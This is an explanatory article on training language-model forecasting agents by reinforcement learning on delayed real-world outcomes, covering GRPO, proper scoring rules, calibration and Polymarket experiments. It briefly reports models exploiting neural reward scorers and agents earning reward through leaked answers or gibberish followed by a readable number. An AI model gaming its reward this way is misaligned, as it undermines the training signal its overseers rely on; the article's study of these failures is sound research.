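# Training Language-Model Search Agents on Real-World Outcomes That Arrive Late

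## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works, and what real-world outcomes change

A language-model search agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece. The agent sends queries to a search engine, reads the pages that come back, reasons about them in writing and gives an answer. If that answer is a decision or a forecast, such as whether the central bank will cut rates in March, nobody can grade it until the event happens or fails to happen, days or months later. Since 2025, several research groups have used these late results to train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Nearly all of this work concerns forecasting. It borrows its methods from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds, and many of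 its difficulties come from the assumptions behind those methods.

### A maths problem with four attempts

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model is a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from question to final answer. Because the draws are random, the same policy gives different rollouts for the same question, and training depends on this variety. The policy produces several rollouts, a checker scores them, and a *policy-gradient* update adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the better rollouts more probable.

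For a single rollout, the update moves the weights in the direction

sum over all steps t of (R − b) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ (everything written so far), and ∇ log π gives the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward for the whole rollout, b is a baseline equal to the expected reward, and the difference R − b is the *advantage*. Without a baseline, a policy whose rewards were all positive would raise the probability of every action it took, and would learn only slowly to favour good attempts over bad ones. Subtracting a well-chosen baseline also makes the updates less erratic.

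An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to supply the baseline, often one about as large as the policy itself. Shao and colleagues removed that expense with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which they introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one question, takes their mean reward as the baseline, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation:

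advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and four rollouts give the answers 210, 200, 190 and 420. Only 210 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, including tokens that had no bearing on the result. If three rollouts had been right, each would have received +0.58 and the one failure −1.73, so a rollout with the rarer result always moves the policy more than one with the common result.

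If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) treats this as wasted computation because, with eight rollouts for every question, a hard question may yield no correct answer and no update, while an easy one gets more attempts than it needs. A standard deviation of zero would also break the formula, so implementations set a small minimum for it, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

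GRPO also limits how far the policy changes in two ways. The first uses a ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The objective multiplies each advantage by this ratio and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a set band around 1. The second is a separate penalty that keeps the policy near a reference copy of itself. The ratio works only while the current policy remains close to the one that generated the rollout.

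A *verifiable reward* is one computed by checking an answer against a fixed standard. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by DeepSeek-AI, is the best-known demonstration of how much such rewards can improve a model. A rule compared the final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones, and a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded correct formatting, but did not use another neural network to score the reasoning because it had observed that models learn to exploit such scorers in large training runs. It trained one version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 updates of 32 questions each. That version's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

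### Adding a search engine

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from models that answer from memory to models that can also look things up. When the model writes a query between two special markers, a program pauses it, sends the query to a search engine, adds the top three passages to the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions.

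The queries are actions, because the policy chose their tokens and an update can make them more or less likely. The passages are observations, which the policy only reads. Jin and colleagues therefore excluded the passages from the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by multiplying each token's term by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if the search engine supplied it. Otherwise the update would also push the model towards writing out whatever encyclopedia text accompanied a right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 on seven question-answering datasets with the exclusion and 0.343 without it.

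The reward in that experiment was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The model made more and more valid searches as training went on, although the reward didn't measure search quality. Jin and colleagues trained it with PPO, and it averaged 0.431, compared with 0.276 after reinforcement learning without a search engine and 0.304 when it was given retrieved passages but no reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore teach a model to search, at least on questions of this kind. Neither algorithm they tested was better in every case. GRPO reached only 0.350 from the same starting model, but did slightly better than PPO from a version already tuned to follow instructions. GRPO also learned faster, but its rewards collapsed in long runs, which is relevant to forecasting because much of the later work there uses GRPO or a variant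 of it.

*ReSearch* (2025), published the same month, also trained searching and reasoning together from final results, using GRPO and no worked examples to imitate. *DeepDiver* (2025) followed two months later with training on the open web. Search-R1 used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so every query searched the same texts. The answer to every question was also recorded before training began.

### The case for slower rewards

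Where no automatic check exists, developers usually rely on human judgement, such as an expert's rating of a proposed treatment or experiment that nobody has tried yet. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this limits what a model can learn, because an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. A tutoring agent's reward might depend on exam results, and a health assistant's on its user's resting heart rate and sleep over many months. Silver and Sutton also want agents to pursue such goals through long streams of experience, where a step may bring no benefit at first, or even do harm, and still contribute to later success.

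Silver and Sutton's essay argues for what would be desirable, but its evidence comes from tasks whose results are easy to check. AlphaProof, one of its main examples, generated a hundred million proofs by interacting with a formal proof system that checked them mechanically. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with exact rules and a clear result at the end of each game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulation to open-ended reality, and that trials of a new drug cannot finish overnight. They see such delays as a possible safety benefit, because they could limit how fast AI improves itself. The delays also make agents harder to train, and the essay contains no experiment that shows how to deal with this problem.

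Forecasting is a modest place to start. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out that forecasts get labelled as time passes, without extra labelling work. When an election ends or a court rules, the result is public and independent of the model. Settling a forecasting question is called *resolution*. An *outcome reward* is a score computed from the resolution, with no judgement of how the agent reached its answer.

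### What an outcome does not provide

| | Checkable task | Real-world outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the reward | Seconds | Days to months |
| What decides the score | Whether the answer is right | The forecast, plus one draw from a chance process |
| What one score covers | A solution, perhaps with a few searches | A long chain of searches and inferences |
| Trying again | Each new attempt gets an informative check | Many forecasts are possible, but the event happens once |
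| Information | Fixed, or a frozen collection | A web that changes and later contains the answer |

Waiting for real-world outcomes limits how often a model can be updated. At one update a day, the 10,400 updates used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take more than 28 years. A system that waits for real events has to get more out of far fewer updates, or work through many questions in parallel. If training continues during the wait, the reward arrives for a stale rollout, one that an older version of the policy wrote, which can push the probability ratio in GRPO far from 1.

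*Credit assignment*, working out which of an agent's actions led to a good or bad result, is already difficult on checkable problems. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, reports that agent rollouts typically last from ten to more than a hundred turns, where each turn is an exchange between the model and its environment. GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent finds the decisive opinion poll on its fourth search and then misreads it, the update will discourage both the search and the misreading. Zhang estimates that at 100 turns the signal about any one action is roughly a hundred times weaker, relative to the noise, than in a single-turn task, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate based on how variance scales. Chance adds another difficulty, because a sound search followed by a sound inference may still end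 in a bad score. One response is to score the searching and reasoning separately with a *process reward*, but this requires trusting whatever does the scoring.

On a maths problem, one can also go back to the middle of a solution, sample several continuations and count how many succeed, to measure how useful the step was. A forecasting agent can produce many forecasts of one election, but the election happens only once, so extra rollouts explore the agent's reasoning without averaging out the luck in the result. Averaging out that luck requires more questions, preferably unrelated ones, because a single surprise can decide fifty questions about the same election.

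Repeating an earlier search is also awkward because the same query returns different pages a week later, and after the event some of them report the result. A forecast of a past event therefore needs a *cutoff*, a date after which no information may reach the agent. Any later information that does reach it is *leakage*. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the evidence, as when a search returns a later article, from leakage through the model's weights, when its original training text already included the outcome. In both cases the agent can earn a high reward for looking up or remembering what it should have forecast. Search-R1 did not have this problem because its task was to look up the answer.

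### Scoring a forecast against a chance event

Right-or-wrong marking does not suit forecasts. If it counted every forecast above 50% as a yes, an agent would gain nothing by distinguishing 55% from 95%. Forecasters use *proper scoring rules* instead, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Two of them recur throughout this field. With q for the forecast probability and y for the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, they are:

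Brier score = (q − y)²

log score = y × log q + (1 − y) × log(1 − q)

The Brier score lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. To use it as a reward, training programs reverse its sign or subtract it from 1. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. It has no lower limit, and a forecast of 0% for an event that then occurs scores minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues used the log score in *Future-as-Label* and avoided this by keeping all forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the penalty to about −6.9 with natural logarithms.

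If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An overconfident forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0025 when the event happens and 0.9025 when it does not, for an expected score of about 0.27. The 0.70 forecast is therefore better on average, even though the 0.95 forecast scores better 70% of the time. The log score ranks them the same way but with a larger gap, at about −0.61 for the 0.70 forecast and −0.93 for the 0.95 forecast.

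For any true chance p and forecast q, a little algebra splits the expected Brier score into two parts:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p), 0.21 in the example, is due to chance, and no skill can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error. It is zero when q equals p, which proves that the rule is proper. For the forecast of 0.95 it is 0.0625, and this small difference is the only signal available for training. On a single question, the forecast of 0.95 scores better by 0.0875 if the event happens, and the forecast of 0.70 scores better by 0.4125 if it doesn't. The average gap would be two standard errors from zero after about 54 independent questions of this sort.

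GRPO has the same problem. It scores all the forecasts in a group against the same outcome, so the highest forecast earns the largest advantage if the event happens, and the lowest does if it doesn't. In a group of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, the 0.70 forecast never earns the largest advantage, even if 0.70 is the true probability. Turtel and colleagues write in *Future-as-Label* that comparing rollouts made from the same information reduces the noise from outcomes. The comparison removes the luck that the whole group shares, but whether training pushes forecasts up or down still depends on the outcome, and the honest forecast gains only when the updates are summed over many questions. Large errors also have to count for more in that sum, and dividing by the group's standard deviation interferes with this. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues,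 2025) linked that fault to overconfident forecasts.

Alongside these scores, researchers report *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers sort forecasts into bins (often ten), find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. A forecaster who gives every question the overall rate of yes answers is well calibrated but nearly useless. As Xu and colleagues put it, forecasts should be as sharp as possible, meaning far from noncommittal, while remaining calibrated. The Brier and log scores reward both qualities.

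Differences that matter in practice look small on these scales. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe published by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a reward based on the Brier score. Always answering 0.5 earns a reward of 0.75. On the validation questions, always answering with the rate of yes outcomes in the training data earns 0.771. A 27-billion-parameter model earned 0.800 before training and 0.829 after 128 updates, with a dip to 0.807 along the way. Most of the difference between a useful forecaster and one that always answers 0.5 is within a few hundredths of a point, so results from small test sets can easily mislead.

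### Two sources of rewards

*Training on past events* uses questions that have already resolved and hides all information from after a cutoff date from the agent. The reward is then available at once, and the training loop can run almost as fast as it does for mathematics. Thinking Machines' recipe, which uses closed prediction markets and no live search, works this way, as does *Future-as-Label*. The difficulty is keeping the later information hidden. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, and excluded articles whose publication dates were missing or ambiguous.

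*Live training* uses questions that are still open when the agent answers and updates the model after they resolve. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, which stores each rollout and adds its reward once the outcome is known. The answer cannot leak because it does not yet exist when the agent searches. Han and colleagues also object that earlier training on past events gave the model its evidence ready-made, so it did not train the model to search. This objection applies more to those datasets than to past events in general, because an agent can search an archive that stops at the cutoff, provided the archive's dates are right.

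## A 14-billion-parameter model trained on resolved Polymarket questions

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract trading at 30 cents implies a forecast of about 30%. The questions range from elections and tennis matches to how often a politician will say a certain word, and thousands have resolved. In 2025 the company Lightning Rod Labs and its academic collaborators published two papers that used resolved Polymarket questions to train small language models.

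### Ranking pairs of forecasts

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, began with a method that needs no numerical reward. A model wrote two forecasts for each question, and training favoured the one closer to the outcome. The 9,800 training questions had all resolved between July and mid-December 2024, and each prompt included summaries of news articles. If the second forecast matched the first, the program tried again up to four times before dropping the question, which left 9,427 usable pairs.

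The training step was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes two texts, one marked as better, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better text more probable relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference. On 2,300 questions that resolved between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025, the Brier score of Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, improved from 0.221 to 0.200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model of the same size, improved from 0.212 to 0.197. The much larger GPT-4o scored 0.196. As a control, Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with the winner of each pair chosen at random, and those models scored 0.214 and 0.212 respectively. Most of the gain therefore came from the outcomes, and little from reading more news.

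Ranking two forecasts shows which was closer to the outcome, but not by how much. If an event doesn't happen, a 4% forecast ranks above an 8% forecast just as it ranks above a 95% one. The paper notes that the Brier score penalizes large errors more heavily because it squares them, but squaring doesn't change which forecast is closer. If the true chance is 70%, an overconfident forecast of 90% ranks above a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten.

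The trained models became bolder. The DeepSeek model's share of forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05, meaning within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, rose from 23.2% to 32.8%. Its share of very bad forecasts, with a score above 0.5, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The gain outweighed the harm on that test, but a method that rewards boldness in this way has no built-in limit to keep a model from becoming too bold.

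### Real and generated questions, with the headlines supplied

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* first appeared in May 2025 and took its final form that November. Turtel and colleagues replaced the ranking with the negative Brier score, so the reward again depended on the size of each error. They started from the same DeepSeek model and 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. A second set of experiments added 100,000 questions that Lightning Rod Labs' software had generated.

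For each Polymarket question, the program picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close. It then used the search service Exa to retrieve news headlines from before that date and put them in the prompt. The model wrote its reasoning and one probability. The model never issued its own queries, so this training covers only half of a search agent's job, turning evidence into a probability. But all rollouts of a question started from the same evidence, which makes them easier to compare.

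The model was trained on each question once, in chronological order. Repeated passes caused severe overfitting because the model had already learned from the outcomes. This setup imitates live training without the waiting, but a live system would also have to handle questions that stay open for months while newer ones resolve.

Turtel and colleagues took more care over the 1,265 test questions than over the training set. Every test forecast was dated after the last resolution in the training data. They kept only markets whose scheduled close had passed. A question such as "Will X happen before July?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so including every market that had resolved so far would have given them too many yes answers. They also had OpenAI's o3 model look for headlines that revealed something nobody could have known on the forecast date, and removed the affected questions.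 The training data may also contain headlines that Exa misdated, and the model would have been rewarded for using any that leaked the answer.

### One outcome for the whole group

Turtel and colleagues sampled four rollouts per question under GRPO. All four are scored against the same outcome, so training on a single question pushes the policy's forecast towards 0 or 1, and only averaging over many questions corrects this.

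Suppose the four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the event's true chance is 70%. The rewards are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01 if it happens, and −0.36, −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81 if it doesn't. Subtracting the group mean gives the advantages in the first two rows below, and weighting those rows by 0.7 and 0.3 and adding them gives the third. The last three rows repeat the calculation with the advantages divided by the group's standard deviation before weighting, as in standard GRPO.

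| Advantage of each forecast | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, event happens | −0.085 | −0.015 | +0.035 | +0.065 |
| Centred, event does not happen | +0.215 | +0.085 | −0.065 | −0.235 |
| **Centred, expected** | +0.005 | **+0.015** | +0.005 | −0.025 |
| Divided, event happens | −1.50 | −0.26 | +0.62 | +1.14 |
| Divided, event does not happen | +1.28 | +0.51 | −0.39 | −1.40 |
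| **Divided, expected** | −0.66 | −0.03 | +0.32 | **+0.38** |

With centred rewards, the honest forecast of 0.7 has the highest reward on average, because the forecast of 0.9 loses much more when the event doesn't happen (0.235) than it gains when the event happens (0.065). If seven of ten such events happen, the forecast of 0.9 totals −0.25 and the forecast of 0.7 totals +0.15. But in about 15% of batches of ten questions, nine or ten of the events happen by chance, and 0.9 gains the most.

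In practice, no two questions are alike. The correction works only because the same weights produce every forecast, so a training update from a question about a tennis match also affects how the model treats similar evidence about an election. The model also has to recognise which questions are comparable.

### How dividing by the standard deviation favours 0.9

Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this averaging. Rewards in the example are more spread out when the event doesn't happen (standard deviation 0.168) than when it does (0.057). The division therefore shrinks the large, rare penalty for overconfidence by a factor of about three relative to the small, frequent gain. As a result, the forecast of 0.9 goes from having the lowest expected advantage of the four to having the highest.

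Matters get worse as the forecasts draw together. In a tight group, the rewards lie almost on a straight line, and the division removes the slope of that line. For a forecast q in a group with mean m and standard deviation s, what remains is close to (q − m)/s if the event happens and −(q − m)/s if it doesn't. The expected advantage is then approximately

(2p − 1) × (q − m) / s

where p is the true chance. For any p above 0.5 this favours the highest forecast in the group, wherever the group happens to be, and for any p below 0.5 it favours the lowest. The approximation holds for the log score as well as the Brier score. A proper scoring rule has in effect turned back into right-or-wrong marking, and the policy drifts towards 0 or 1 without a stopping point in between.

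Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, analysed the fault for yes-or-no events in general. They showed that subtracting the group mean leaves the expected advantage proportional to the true one, with a factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G rollouts. With the division, it becomes approximately

p × (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀) / σ₀

Here r₁ is the forecast's reward if the event happens, μ₁ is the policy's average reward in that case, and σ₁ is the typical standard deviation within a group. The subscript 0 marks the same quantities when the event doesn't happen. If a policy spreads its forecasts evenly between 0 and 1, σ₀ and σ₁ are equal and there is little distortion. Once its forecasts cluster above 0.5, σ₀ exceeds σ₁, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. The forecasts then rise further, widening the gap between σ₀ and σ₁.

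In their simplest experiment, Bereket and Leskovec sorted 10,000 artificial questions into 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers, and trained a minimal model whose only output was a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. With a log-score reward and standard GRPO, the model learned to give 0.99 to every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 to the rest. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. When forecasts above 0.5 counted as yes, both versions were right about 75% of the time, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

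The same thing happened with a real language model and real laboratory data. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Calibration error was 0.292 when training divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't, while accuracy barely changed (67% and 68%). PPO, which doesn't use this division, was also well calibrated. Part of the gap arose because they deliberately evaluated a late version of the run with the division, to see where the training was heading, even though its validation reward had begun to fall early. Stopping earlier would have hidden some of the damage but also cut short whatever else the model was learning.

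### Questions with several possible outcomes

An election with five candidates has five possible rewards for each forecast, and each of those has its own spread within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, which describes a forecasting agent that does its own searching, extended the analysis to this case. They proved that centring alone preserves the direction of the expected update for any group of two or more. With the division, the update pulls the policy towards a distorted set of probabilities:

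q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j) / (σⱼ + ε)]

Here q(k) is the correct probability of outcome k given the evidence, σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards across the policy's forecasts when k is the outcome, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum over all outcomes j makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The distorted target equals the correct one only if σ is the same for every outcome. For the four forecasts in the table, the correct 70% becomes about 87%, which is why a forecast of 0.9 did better than one of 0.8.

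With more than two outcomes, the target can be overconfident, but it can also rank the outcomes wrongly. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviation of the rewards is half as large when the leader wins as when either of the others does, the target becomes 67%, 20% and 13%. If it is twice as large, the target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second candidate the favourite. The proof assumes a very large group of rollouts that all read the same evidence. Groups of 16 agents that each run their own searches satisfy neither assumption exactly. The proof also covers only a single moment in training, and each update changes the standard deviations and hence the target. Measuring the practical effect therefore required an experiment.

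Ye and colleagues trained four versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, using either the Brier or the log score as the reward, each with and without the division. They then collected 3,188 forecasts from each version. Their Brier scores are not comparable with the others in this section because, for questions with several outcomes, the score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all the options and runs from 0 to 2.

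| Reward used in training | Division | Brier score | Log score | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Each invalid answer received the worst possible score, and those answers account for roughly half of the Brier gap in the first pair. The log-reward pair is cleaner evidence because both versions produced few invalid answers and the gap is just as large. In that pair, the model trained with the division scored worse than it had before training (0.731) and slightly worse than a forecaster who gives every option the same probability (0.771). When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid under both versions, the differences in score remained significant, but the differences in accuracy did not. The division mainly harmed calibration,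 by pushing probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had already dropped the division by the standard deviation for mathematics, but for a different reason. The standard deviation is small when nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The right answer to each question still gets the highest reward. In forecasting, the division changes the relative weight of the possible outcomes of a single question, and therefore which answer is best.

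### Removing the division, ReMax and the guardrails

Turtel and colleagues identified the problem before this theory was available. Their Modified GRPO omits the division and otherwise keeps the same settings, including four rollouts per question. A few large errors can dominate an update, but the Brier score limits this risk because no single loss can exceed 1.

They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, designed for training models on human preferences. Li and colleagues wanted PPO's results without its second network. Their baseline is the reward of the *greedy* answer, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step:

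advantage = reward of the sampled answer − reward of the greedy answer

In forecasting, the same outcome would score both answers, so the subtraction would remove most of the luck. Turtel and colleagues use the same name for a method whose baseline is learned by a network during training. Such a network can estimate how well the model usually does on a question, but it can't account for how the event turns out. If the expected reward is −0.21 and every rollout predicts 0.7, all of them get an advantage of +0.12 when the event happens and −0.28 when it doesn't. These advantages average to zero if the true chance is 70%, so the method is sound, but it leaves in noise that a group mean would remove. Their ReMax runs also used twice the learning rate, so only the comparison between GRPO and Modified GRPO isolates the effect of the division.

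Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% under modified GRPO. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model trained with standard GRPO reasoned that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0.000. Modified GRPO had a different failure, in which some answers switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence and others broke down into fragments.

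Nothing in a Brier score discourages gibberish as long as a readable number follows it. Turtel and colleagues therefore added guardrails:

- an automatic scorer deducted reward for out-of-place foreign text, for nonsense and for answers without an explanation, and could add some for a good explanation;
- an answer with no readable probability received −1, the worst Brier reward;
- limits on length and a rule for stopping early protected the longer runs.

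Deductions of this kind don't depend on the forecast probability, so an honest forecast still scores best. With the guardrails and the larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges, and garbled text became less common but still occurred. The guardrails and the extra data were introduced together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Accuracy and calibration on 1,265 questions

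Of the methods used to train on the 10,000 real questions alone, ReMax produced the most accurate model, with a Brier score of 0.199 and a calibration error of 0.067. For the main result, Turtel and colleagues used ReMax to train the model on the larger set, then sampled seven forecasts for each question and combined them. In these tests, an answer without a readable probability counted as a forecast of 50%.

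| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Modified GRPO, larger training set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, larger training set, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the distance between the original model and the market. The improvement over the original model is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over o1 is much less certain, at 0.011 with a p-value below 0.05. Modified GRPO's lead of 0.010 isn't statistically significant. Some of the 0.011 lead may come from combining seven forecasts, since combining forecasts usually helps any model and Turtel and colleagues report no seven-forecast version of o1. The step from 0.199 to 0.190 likewise reflects both the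 ensemble and a tenfold increase in the number of added questions.

The trained models stand out in calibration, with errors at least a third lower than o1's. Modified GRPO was better calibrated than ReMax, but their Brier scores were practically the same, so these results give little reason to prefer either. Both avoid the division, which seems to matter more than the choice of baseline.

OpenAI's o1 dates from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have since replaced it. The comparison showed that training on outcomes alone could raise a small model to the level of o1, which Turtel and colleagues guess was 10 to 100 times larger. It gives little indication of how much the same training would improve a current model that already forecasts well.

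### Betting against the market

A forecaster can be less accurate than a market and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. To test for this, Turtel and colleagues simulated one bet on every test question. The simulation bought one "yes" share if the model's probability was above the market price and one "no" share if it was below. Each bet included an extra cent for fees and slippage (trading at a slightly worse price than the one quoted). The ReMax ensemble spent $433 and made a $52 profit, a return the paper puts at about 10%. Modified GRPO made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39.

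These totals imply an average price of about 34 cents a share, so the model mostly bought the side with the lower market probability. About 38% of its bets won. The model could profit despite the market's better Brier score because, with one-share bets, only whether its forecast is above or below the market price matters. If the market probability is 50%, the model's forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%, the model's forecast is far worse than the market's, but its bet has an expected profit of 9 cents after the fee.

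If the market prices were right and the questions were independent, luck would typically move the total by up to about $17. The $52 profit is therefore hard to attribute to luck, although luck would have a larger effect if the questions were related. The $13 lead over o1 could easily be chance. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model did no better than chance on questions where the market was confident.

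The test used simulated bets, not real money. The simulation assumes that a share was always available within a cent of the last quoted price, which is generous for a thinly traded market. Its one-share bets are also too small to move prices as a serious trader's orders would. Turtel and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of what the model could earn in financial markets, which are thousands of times larger.

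## How much one outcome can teach: five scoring rules and a football test

Training on outcomes averages over resolved questions, so the number of those questions limits how small an error it can correct. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of independent events, each with a true chance of 70%. One always says 70% and the other always says 80%.

### Telling 70% from 80%

When the event happens, the 80% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 and the 70% forecast 0.09, so the overconfident forecaster is ahead by 0.05. When it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.49, and the overconfident forecaster is behind by 0.15. On average, the honest forecaster leads by

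0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01

The lead on any one question is either +0.15 or −0.05, two values that lie 0.20 apart. Its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is nine times the average lead. Over n questions, the standard error of the average is 0.092 / √n. The lead equals two standard errors when

0.01 = 2 × 0.092 / √n, so √n ≈ 18.4 and n ≈ 340

Even with 340 questions, the measured lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. A four-in-five chance of reaching that mark takes about 680. The same steps work for any true chance p and any error d:

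n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed. If the true chance is 70%, an error of five percentage points requires more than 1,300 questions, and an error of two points requires 8,400.

Training updates can be useful without being statistically certain, as long as they point the right way more often than the wrong way. In about one in five batches of 32 such questions, the 80% forecast would still score better.

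The size of a dataset therefore matters less than how many of its questions help correct the same error. If a model's forecasts are all too high, every outcome helps correct them, but if it overestimates only the chances of ceasefires, only questions about ceasefires or something the model treats as similar will help. Seven thousand questions divided evenly among 20 unrelated kinds would leave 350 for each, just enough to detect a ten-point error.

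### Five rewards with the same ideal answer

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had about that many questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They generated yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. Each prompt included summaries of earlier news articles, so the model didn't have to search.

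The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model, five times, changing only the reward between runs. Each run had 200 updates with a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per question. If the batch size counts questions, a run used 6,400 outcomes, slightly less than one pass through the data. The researchers centred the advantages but did not divide them by the standard deviation.

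All five rewards were proper scoring rules, so the true chance was always the best answer on average. The rules differ in how heavily they penalise errors at different probabilities. For a small error, the expected loss is approximately

½ × w(p) × (q − p)²

where q is the forecast and w(p) is a weight that depends on the rule. The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. The log score has a weight of 1 / (p(1 − p)), which grows towards 0 and 1. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²) and puts somewhat more weight on the middle. The beta scores let the designer choose where the weight goes: Beta(2,8) concentrates it at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) around 50%.

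With unlimited data and a model that could adjust every forecast separately, these weights would make no difference. But a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that improves some forecasts can worsen others. The scoring rule determines which errors take priority. Under the Brier score, forecasting 10% when the true chance is 2% adds the same expected penalty as forecasting 58% when the true chance is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds about four times as much penalty as the second.

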